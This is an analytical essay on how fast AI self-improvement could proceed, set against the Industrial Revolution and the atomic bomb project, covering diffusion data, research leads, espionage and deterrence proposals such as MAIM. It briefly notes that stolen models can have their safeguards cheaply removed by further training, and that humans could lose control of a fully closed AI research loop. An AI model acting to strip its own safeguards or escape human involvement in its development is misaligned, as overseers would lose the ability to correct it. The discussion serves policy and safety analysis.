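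In his mathematical argument, a mutation that gives its carriers an advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. At 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 220,000 years. If improvements to the brain had quickly become tiny, its evolution would have almost stopped.

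Yudkowsky then considers what happens on this steady curve when the improver itself gets better. He argues that an AI system too weak to improve itself much will get stuck, while one that is strong enough will climb the curve faster and faster. He expects few systems to stay in between for long. Human engineers should also find the climb easier than evolution did, because they can plan a whole design in advance. Evolution, which can't plan ahead, has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel.

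Yudkowsky himself discusses several objections, including that selection for intelligence may have intensified as early humans increasingly competed by outwitting one another, which could hide falling returns. He accepts that this could explain the apparent acceleration, but thinks the mutation argument leaves little room for a steep fall in returns.

A more serious objection is that humans outdid chimpanzees largely because they acquired language and could accumulate knowledge across generations. A species can start doing this only once, so AI systems might gain much less by going beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely over this threshold, since they pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, while AI systems can copy entire skills. But he concedes that a small amount of sharing might bring most of the benefit. The fossil record cannot settle this. It includes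 only one lineage that reached human intelligence, and if none had, nobody would be here to study it.

Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method. He favours what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts an event from the record of similar events instead of from a theory of its inner workings. He grouped a future singularity with four earlier transitions after which growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he predicted another transition, lasting a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. This was a bold forecast, but it concerned the whole economy and did not require knowing how intelligence improves. Hanson thought that new abstractions of the kind Yudkowsky used should first be shown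 to work on familiar subjects.

Yudkowsky answered that people who take the outside view choose different groups of events and get different answers. Kurzweil compared the singularity with Moore's law, Hanson compared it with farming, and one online commenter compared it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also thought that a pattern recorded while human brains stayed the same might not hold once minds could be redesigned.

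Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the effects of extra computing power. Hanson modelled a future economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, in which more computers meant more workers. Yudkowsky thought that better minds would matter much more than additional ones, arguing that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Hanson replied that leaving the quality of minds out of a formal model did not mean he considered it negligible.

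Yudkowsky also dismissed attempts to predict AI by plotting the growth of computing power, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount can do. Events since 2013 have weakened this part of his argument. Forethought describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as basically a larger version of GPT-2, but it could write working code and poetry, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. If a large part of the gain in intelligence comes from scale, a company that wants a much better model may need more chips, and its feedback loop can then run only as fast as factories make them.

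## The Industrial Revolution: faster invention and slower economic change

Faster research at an AI company does not by itself change how anyone farms, treats patients or builds houses. The usual analogy for how invention changes the wider economy is the Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand work to powered machinery that began in eighteenth-century Britain. Some cite it to show how much AI could change, and others to show how long such changes take. Economic historians have measured growth in the early decades and found it smaller and later than most people expect.

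### Engines, coal and machine tools

Coal mines fill with water as miners dig deeper. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed a steam engine at a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. The engine burned coal from the mine and pumped out its water. Drainage let miners reach deeper seams, and the extra coal made fuel cheaper, which gave more people a reason to build and improve engines.

Steam engines improved slowly by the standards of AI. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that the first engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, so they made sense only where coal cost almost nothing. James Watt's engine of the 1770s needed less than 9 pounds, and by about 1840 the best engines in Cornwall needed roughly 3. Cornwall had tin and copper mines but no coal, and from 1811 its mine managers published monthly figures for each engine's fuel use, which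 let engineers see which designs worked best. Fuel use fell from 45 pounds to 3 in about 130 years, halving roughly every 33 years. The training efficiency of AI models has recently doubled about every four and a half months.

Much of this came from trial and error. In *Making sense of the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Iskander Rehman repeats George Musser's point that the early steam pumps were built by tinkering, without a solid understanding of thermodynamics. The French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824. AI researchers have also built systems that worked before anyone could explain why, and the history of steam power suggests that the lack of a theory need not stop progress.

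Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, also formed a feedback loop. Watt's engine leaked steam until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine in 1774 that could bore a large cylinder accurately enough for the piston to fit. Wilkinson then bought one of Watt's first engines to blow air into his iron furnaces. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a long screw moved the cutting tool, and any error in that screw reappeared in every screw the lathe cut. A mechanic could correct a new screw by hand and fit it to the next lathe, which would cut more accurate screws.

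Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, uses "weak recursion" to mean that a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. "Strong recursion", in which a technology develops its successor on its own, has never happened as far as anyone knows. The essay classes the speed-up METR found at Anthropic as weak recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and people probably wrote most of the specifications. The speed-up also depended on Anthropic buying far more computing power to run its models, much as the spread of steam power depended on mine owners' capital.

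Coal mining shows how much the work left to humans can matter. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines and later hauled the coal, but men still cut it with picks. In 1913, two centuries after Newcomen's engine, machines cut only about 8% of British coal, and the industry employed more than a million people. The historian Michael Flinn estimated that output rose from about 3 million tons in 1700 to 30 million in 1830, or 1.8% a year. Mine owners achieved this growth largely by hiring more workers.

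Weak recursion covers a wide range of speeds, however. A process in which people still did 1% of the work would count as weak, but by the bottleneck calculation for software tools, it could run up to 100 times as fast as one in which they did everything.

### A revolution that was hard to see

Historians used to think the new machines brought a sudden take-off. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates of British growth in 1962, and Nicholas Crafts revised them in 1985. The table shows annual growth in output per head.

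| Period | Deane and Cole (1962) | Crafts (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | −0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

Crafts's figures are lower mainly because he gave less weight to cotton and the other industries that were growing fastest. Cotton output was growing very quickly, but most people still worked in farming, building, domestic service and trades that had barely changed. At 0.52% a year, output per head takes more than 130 years to double. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI by giving too much weight to software, because that is the industry where work has changed most and the records are best.

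Growth eventually sped up. Estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) imply growth of about 0.2% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.4% in the second half, 0.7% from 1800 to 1850 and 1% from 1850 to 1870. Steam contributed very little at first. Crafts calculated in 2004 that it added 0.02 percentage points a year or less to the growth of output per worker before 1830, and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, roughly 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent of 1769. Britain's steam power grew from only about 160,000 horsepower in 1830 to about two million in 1870.

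Wages took even longer to respond. Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. Allen argues that the new machinery raised the demand for capital, which pushed up profits, and that wages recovered once the owners had saved and invested enough to equip the growing workforce. Other historians disagree about the timing. In Gregory Clark's wage series, workers gained earlier, so the period of slow wage growth may have been shorter than sixty years.

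Electricity arrived in a far richer economy and still took about forty years to change manufacturing. It is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and improve as they use it. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply more than half until about 1920.

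The delay had a physical cause. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. The first factories to go electric replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. The new layout required new buildings, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked.

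American manufacturing productivity, counting labour and capital together, grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, up from less than 1% a year in the previous two decades. David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. The productivity statistics of 1910 would have given little sign that electricity mattered.

### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

The most quoted comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In an early version, from an interview with *The Guardian*, he expected a change ten times bigger "and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He repeated both figures in a talk at Stanford in June 2026 and added that people would later realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

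On the 20VC podcast, Hassabis described the change brought by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions compressed*. He saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, but thought it still required several major advances, such as continuous learning and long-term planning. His claim is therefore about a system that does not exist yet, and applying it to today's chatbots stretches it.

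Hassabis did not say how he measures "bigger", and the implied growth rate depends heavily on the measure. On Broadberry's estimates, British output per head rose by about 75% between 1750 and 1850. Ten times that gain is 750%, which over a decade means growth of about 24% a year. But if "ten times" means ten successive changes of that size, output per head would rise about 270-fold over the decade, or by 75% every year. China's economy grew by about 10% a year in its fastest decades. Even the lower rate would be unprecedented in a large country, and the past offers no evidence for either number. The comparison is more about the scale of the change Hassabis has in mind than about how it would happen.

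### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists would discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

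Since people would not think any faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version, in which technology advances at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would also struggle to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

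The arithmetic uses the same kind of growth equation as the models of AI research. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, total research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

A simplified sum shows why the answer is so much larger than 10. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so an ordinary century of progress takes about 1,250 times the research done this year. To fit that into ten years, research effort would have to average 125 times today's level. If it grew at a constant rate from today's level, it would end about 850 times higher. This sum leaves out duplicated work, so it does not match their figure exactly. The rate at which ideas get harder to find does not affect the sum, because researchers have to find the same ideas either way.

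MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches the human total just when power shortages stop training runs from growing, and no software feedback loop appears. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, because models become more efficient and companies keep adding computers. Over ten years that is about a ten million-fold increase, which is a thousand times the requirement and enough on their model for more than 300 years of progress at present rates. Elsewhere they put the conservative figure at ten billion-fold, which does not fit their own table.

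That margin depends on the allowance for experiments, which is a matter of judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend it by arguing that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials stayed slow. They add that AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on choosing the best experiments, and could reuse old data. These are reasonable arguments for a large speed-up, but they do not establish that a factor of ten is a large enough allowance. The estimate also starts when AI matches the research effort of all humans, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades.

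MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate the pace of invention, and many of the century's achievements they list mattered only after people had built a great deal. One is solar power. By their figures, its price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That growth took nearly fifty years and amounts to about 17 doublings, each of which cut the price by roughly 27%. Better research might lower the price at each step, but people would still have to make and install the panels.

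MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to close this gap. Past machines needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines brought smaller and smaller gains. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, factories could build more factories without waiting for workers, a process they call an industrial explosion. They write that general-purpose robots are currently about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They accept that people would have to help build the first dexterous robots, so the explosion would start fairly gradually.

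### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson based his forecast of an economy that doubles in a week to a month on a pattern he had described in a 2000 paper. He treated the Industrial Revolution as the start of one in a long sequence of eras, each with steady exponential growth far faster than in the era before.

| Era | Began about | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | 150 times |
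| Farming | 5000 BC | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | the last few centuries | 6.3 years | 145 times |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. If the next era were faster than industry by a factor in the same range, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. In a 2008 article, Hanson used a doubling time of 15 years for the present economy, which is closer to world statistics. That makes the step from farming to industry only 60-fold and the next doubling time between three weeks and three months. His forecast overlaps both ranges. Hunting and farming each lasted seven to nine doublings, and industry has now had about as many, so Hanson thought another change could come this century.

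The pattern rests on only three speed-ups. Their similar sizes, between 145-fold and 250-fold, may reflect a law of growth, or they may be a coincidence, partly produced by the choice of where one era ends and the next begins. Nobody counted hunters or early farmers, and errors in the estimates of their numbers lead to errors in the doubling times. Kremer's model, in which growth speeds up smoothly as population rises, fits much of the same history but makes a different prediction. Ben Garfinkel reviewed this debate in 2020 and thought the evidence from before modern times was too poor to decide between such accounts.

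Hanson's series also does not identify what causes a new era, and it cannot be used to tell whether AI, or anything else now under way, is starting one. People living through a change of era may notice little. In Britain, by Crafts's estimates, growth per head rose from zero to half a percent a year over some seventy years. The series does not rule out a much faster change next time, but it provides no way to recognise one early.

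### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI, like the Industrial Revolution, will change the economy slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet and should not be treated as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) described AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He and Hassabis therefore disagree more about how soon AI will matter than about whether it will.

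Kapoor and Narayanan separate invention, innovation and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into use. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan applied this framework to programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation, a product that makes the invention useful. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it goes further when people reorganise around the technology, for example by having software made for each person. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many things limit how quickly a new capability affects the economy, because companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. Factory owners faced the same kind of limit when they put a motor in place of the steam engine.

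Narayanan's evidence for the lag includes figures from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that on an average day less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users had been using the more capable reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But Altman gave those numbers in August 2025 to show how quickly they had changed. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. Part of the lag had existed because most people never opened the menu for choosing a model, and a new default removed that part in days. Other limits, such as regulation or the layout of a hospital's records, will be harder to remove.

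Their position on recursive self-improvement has shifted a little. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as expecting it to follow the pattern of slow diffusion. In the July 2026 talk, he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

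In September 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is led by AI. He objected to reading it as a sign of an intelligence explosion, because several steps lie between the two. A company can hand tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Even faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement, and self-improvement need not lead to an explosion.

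His precedent is software engineering. He wrote that a year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies then reached that point, but they shipped software only moderately faster, the benefit to users was unclear, and they still needed engineers. He expects AI research to follow the same course, with AI doing the tasks people can specify and people doing the work in between that is hard to specify.

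This forecast is hard to refute because any work that AI takes over can be counted, in hindsight, as work that was specifiable. Measuring how much human time the in-between work takes per finished project would make the forecast testable. If that time stays roughly constant while AI improves, Narayanan is right about the bottleneck. If it keeps shrinking, the bottleneck is easing, even if it never disappears.

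Narayanan also raises what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual researchers have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has been advancing more slowly. He thinks AI may make this worse, since researchers who use the same few models may end up with similar ideas. He says it is too early to know whether this will affect companies that let AI lead their research. However, he thinks humans could lose control of AI development if it became a fully closed loop, with no people in it. He would rather governments regulate such loops than limit computing power.

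The journalist Derek Thompson praises the essay but takes seriously that it may be wrong. He agrees that AI's effect on the labour market so far looks like that of a normal technology. Employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson is much less convinced about safety, because AI has acquired dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee.

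### More code, slightly more software

Narayanan's claim about software can now be compared with data from Demirer, Musolff and Yang. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), coding activity rose by up to 180% when programmers used AI, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Each step between writing code and people using the software lost most of the gain. The drop from 180% to 30% is about what the bottleneck calculation gives if writing code is a little over a third of the work of a release and the rest goes no faster. Downloads are limited by users' time, which has not increased. New releases may also each serve few people, or need more time to find their users. Early electric factories similarly saved on power with little change in output. That parallel doesn't guarantee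 that a surge will follow, and the study cannot show whether companies are now reorganising their work around AI as factory owners eventually did around motors.

Meanwhile, AI's ability to do paid work has grown quickly. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, reports on a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs in which AI systems attempt the kinds of projects that clients give online freelancers. They succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. The test does not measure how many clients have replaced freelancers with AI.

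Businesses have taken up AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use it. In the latest figures, reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and elsewhere, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both figures come from the same question. The 2023 figure of about 4% came from a narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services, so comparing it with the later figures would exaggerate the growth.

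If the share of American firms using AI rises by 6 percentage points a year, it will reach half a little under five years after mid-2026. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power. The two figures measure different things, because a firm counts as a user if its staff use AI for anything at all, while a factory that got half its power from motors had already spent a lot of money on them. The Census figure also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with thousands. The comparison supports the claim that AI is entering firms faster than electricity did, but not that it is changing them faster.

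### Time to adapt

People may have less time to adapt to AI than they had in the Industrial Revolution. On Allen's figures, British workers waited about sixty years for wages to catch up, and American factory owners took forty to learn how to use electricity. Most of that time went on building engines, railways, power stations and new factories. AI reaches its users through computers and networks they already have, so at least that part of the delay is shorter. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI companies also have strong incentives to get their systems used across the economy, because they have to justify their research spending.

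Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal with a new tool for breaking into computers can use it the same day, but a hospital may take months to install the repair. The delay that matters to defenders is therefore their own, however long AI takes to raise national output. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should invest in society's ability to withstand such attacks, because restricting the technology would be costly and would work badly.

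AI laboratories also adopt AI unusually fast, because they write the tools they use and can change their own procedures without asking a regulator. At OpenAI, the agents' total working time overtook the research staff's in the summer of 2026. An AI laboratory could go through several rounds of improvement while a law firm was still deciding which product to buy. If the firm waited from 2026 until 2028, it would be choosing among newer models. Factory owners who delayed electrification also got better motors, but motors did not change much in a year.

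Faster research need not bring equally fast economic change. Technologik argues that even if models improve quickly, automating the economy means dealing with court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political resistance. Neither a doubling of AI progress at Anthropic nor MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of invention is therefore evidence that output or wages will rise equally fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse's industrial explosion would need robots that can do skilled manual work, and until those exist, people will set the pace of construction, nursing and coal mining.

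Slow diffusion can also slow the research. Laboratories pay for chips partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect sales. If customers adopted AI no faster than factories adopted motors, revenue would eventually fall short of the cost of the next round of computers, unless better software had by then reduced the need for more computers. Progress in steam power also depended on sales. Newcomen's engine became more efficient because mine owners kept buying engines, and they kept buying because households and ironworks wanted the coal.

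## The atomic bomb project: secrecy, national lead and international control

Slow adoption in the wider economy would not stop governments from competing over AI. People who discuss that competition usually compare it with the race for the atomic bomb, but they draw very different conclusions. Some want one secret, concentrated AI project, and some expect the country that finishes first to dominate the rest. Others hope that threats will deter rivals, or that an international agency could control the technology. Someone can accept one of these conclusions without accepting the others.

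### What the money bought

All five major powers in the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, and only the United States succeeded before the war ended. Ord (2022) treats this as a natural experiment in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. For its first three years, the American programme had little money and was managed by a poorly run committee, whose head filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. In September 1942 the government gave the work top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. It spent more than 100 times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

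The programme cost about $1.8 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, almost one in a thousand Americans. Scientific work, including the design of the bombs at Los Alamos, accounted for about 8% of the cost. About 60% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories separated uranium-235 from the chemically identical but far more common uranium-238.

Ord divides such work into "insight", which depends on a few very talented people, and "grind", which money and ordinary labour can supply. The government could buy enormous amounts of grind, but it could not have found many more first-rate physicists in the time available. Automated AI research would weaken this distinction, because a company could buy computers to do the work of researchers. A crash programme might then achieve more with AI than it could with uranium.

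A government would also have less to add to AI development than it had to the bomb project. In 1942 no private body would have paid for Oak Ridge, whereas AI companies already spend on a larger scale and compete with one another. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. To copy the Manhattan Project, a government would therefore have to take over these companies or make them cooperate, whereas Groves never had to do this with rival bomb-makers.

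### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain from Nazi Germany, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He told few people and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in 2014 that he doubted the patent was much use (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

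News of fission became public in January 1939. Only two people had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the previous six years, but now Enrico Fermi, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of one independently within about a week. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish anything about it, but a bad cold delayed him. He persuaded Fermi, but Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

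Szilard had more success later, when he stopped Fermi from publishing the finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and given up on it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Publishing Fermi's measurement might have helped the German bomb project, but nobody can tell whether the Germans would have paid attention to it. They apparently never noticed a correct result that Soviet physicists published in an American journal in 1940.

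Szilard's reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and acting in time led Katja Grace to check the story (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she concluded that he achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. His campaign probably contributed to the censorship that followed and made physicists more aware of what others might do with their work.

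Once fission was public, the next step was obvious to any competent physicist. The same is probably true of many improvements in AI, where several companies work on similar problems with similar tools.

### What the spies delivered

Government secrecy was far stricter than Szilard's, but it leaked too. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had started to disappear from the journals. By one Soviet estimate, spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages, including the news that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

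Official publications revealed more than their editors intended. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released the Smyth Report, which described much of the project but left out some key details. Its first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed the sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the subject mattered. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists in Pennsylvania held seminars on the report and worked out some of the sensitive physics it omitted.

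Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He uses this to argue against a proposal to develop very capable AI systems first and do the safety work just before they become dangerous. If rivals are only months behind, the leader has almost no time for safety research, so it has to happen alongside development. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as sympathisers in many Western universities, but expects spying to remain effective.

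Secrecy also does harm inside the country that keeps it. President Roosevelt confined nuclear policy to a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss it. Ord thinks this was a major mistake, because the scientists had done much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, likewise conclude that secrecy may prevent proper deliberation and destroy the trust that countries need to reach an agreement.

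### When the secret is a file

Soviet scientists had very detailed information on the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium before they could test one in August 1949. A thief who copies a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone with the model can cheaply remove its developer's safeguards by training it a little further.

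Such a file would probably be harder to keep secret than the work at Los Alamos was. Groves could put his scientists behind a fence in the desert and censor their letters, whereas staff at AI companies move to competitors, and the companies sell access to their models to anyone who pays. Ord thought a commercial setting in peacetime might make secrets much harder to protect.

Self-acceleration makes stolen methods go out of date faster. Training efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months, so a method that is six months old when stolen is about 2.5 times less efficient than the leader's current one, and the gap would be larger if progress were speeding up. But a stolen model that can do research gives the thief an artificial research staff. Soviet spying saved perhaps two years of a bomb programme that would otherwise have taken about six. Stealing a fully automated researcher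 could remove the leader's whole advantage in software, and the race would then depend mainly on who had more computers.

### Four years of monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had only 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, according to figures the government later released. The monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American policy in these years as an attempt to lock in the advantage by building a larger stockpile. But by Ord's dates the American lead shrank from four years on the fission bomb to between one and three years on the fusion bomb, depending on which Soviet test counts as the first fusion test.

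Some argue that a much shorter lead in AI could matter much more than the American lead in atomic weapons did. Having one bomb did not speed up work on the next, so the American lead was only a head start. An AI company that had automated its research would use each improvement to make the next one sooner, and could start doing so before its rivals.

The growth equation for AI research makes this claim more precise. Suppose two companies follow the same curve, one always three months behind the other, and software initially takes 4.5 months to double. The table compares steady doubling with the accelerating curve that follows full automation under Chan and colleagues' average values.

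| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's software relative to the rival's, steady doubling | Leader's software relative to the rival's, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times as good | 1.6 times as good |
| 13 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 35 |

The lead stays at three months, but the amount of progress that fits into three months grows. This doesn't prove that the first company to automate its research wins. The last row is close to the point where the equation reaches infinity and stops being believable. If software ran into a limit before then, the rival would reach the same limit three months later and the gap would close. The calculation also assumes that the two companies have equal resources, so a rival with twice the computing power could close the gap, as could theft.

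Better software would also have to give a state power over other states. The first atomic bomb was already a weapon, and an aircraft could deliver it within weeks. Software that is 35 times as efficient may be decisive for cyberattacks, which need little equipment, but it doesn't produce ships or soldiers, and factories would still have to build any new weapon it designed. So a brief lead in AI is most likely to resemble a monopoly on atomic bombs in fields where software alone can do damage.

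### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

By the early 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could expect to win a war by starting one. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an AI version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

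Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of such a system could endanger all of them. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would spy on the project and sabotage it without waiting to see which one occurred. They would begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance and holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the United States and China are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They identify fully automated AI research as a likely trigger for sabotage, since it is the quickest way to a decisive lead.

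Under nuclear deterrence, a government can retaliate after an attack, so it has to know whether one has happened, but under MAIM it has to attack before its rival succeeds, so it has to know how close the rival is. If it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary training run, and if it acts too late, the rival may already be able to defend itself.

In Li and colleagues' model, even an ideal observer who sees every improvement may have only a few months left to respond once it is clear that progress is accelerating. A foreign intelligence service would see far less, and its government would still have to decide and act.

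In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected to MAIM mainly because AI progress is hard to observe. He argued that intelligence agencies might watch the wrong signs, such as the number of chips, and that more effective spying could itself raise tensions. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and doubted that threats of preventive attack would bring stability. A nuclear-armed state might treat a missile strike on its data centres as an act of war, whatever the attacker's reasons.

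Sabotage may also be too ineffective to support the argument. The Allies, already at war with Germany, had to attack the Norwegian heavy-water plant several times. Destroying a data centre delays a project, but a copy of the model can survive and run elsewhere.

An older idea borrowed from nuclear strategy contradicts MAIM. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, nobody would dare to sabotage a data centre, so MAIM would deter no one. Both proposals follow from deterrence theory, but they differ over whether an attack on an AI project is more dangerous than the project's success.

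Mutual assured destruction also became stable partly because extra warheads eventually made little difference. According to Klyman and Piliero, advantages in AI do not level off in this way. A state that accepted a balance this year could not be sure it would still have one next year. MAIM is most plausible for projects that need vast, conspicuous data centres, and least plausible for a feedback loop driven by better software on computers the company already owns.

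### The Baruch Plan

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the Soviets could become partners in controlling it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Soviet spies had already obtained many of the secrets, so in hindsight telling the Soviets would have given away little.

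The American government made a more ambitious proposal after the war. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. No country would have its own enrichment plants, so an inspector who found one would know at once that its owner had broken the rules. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

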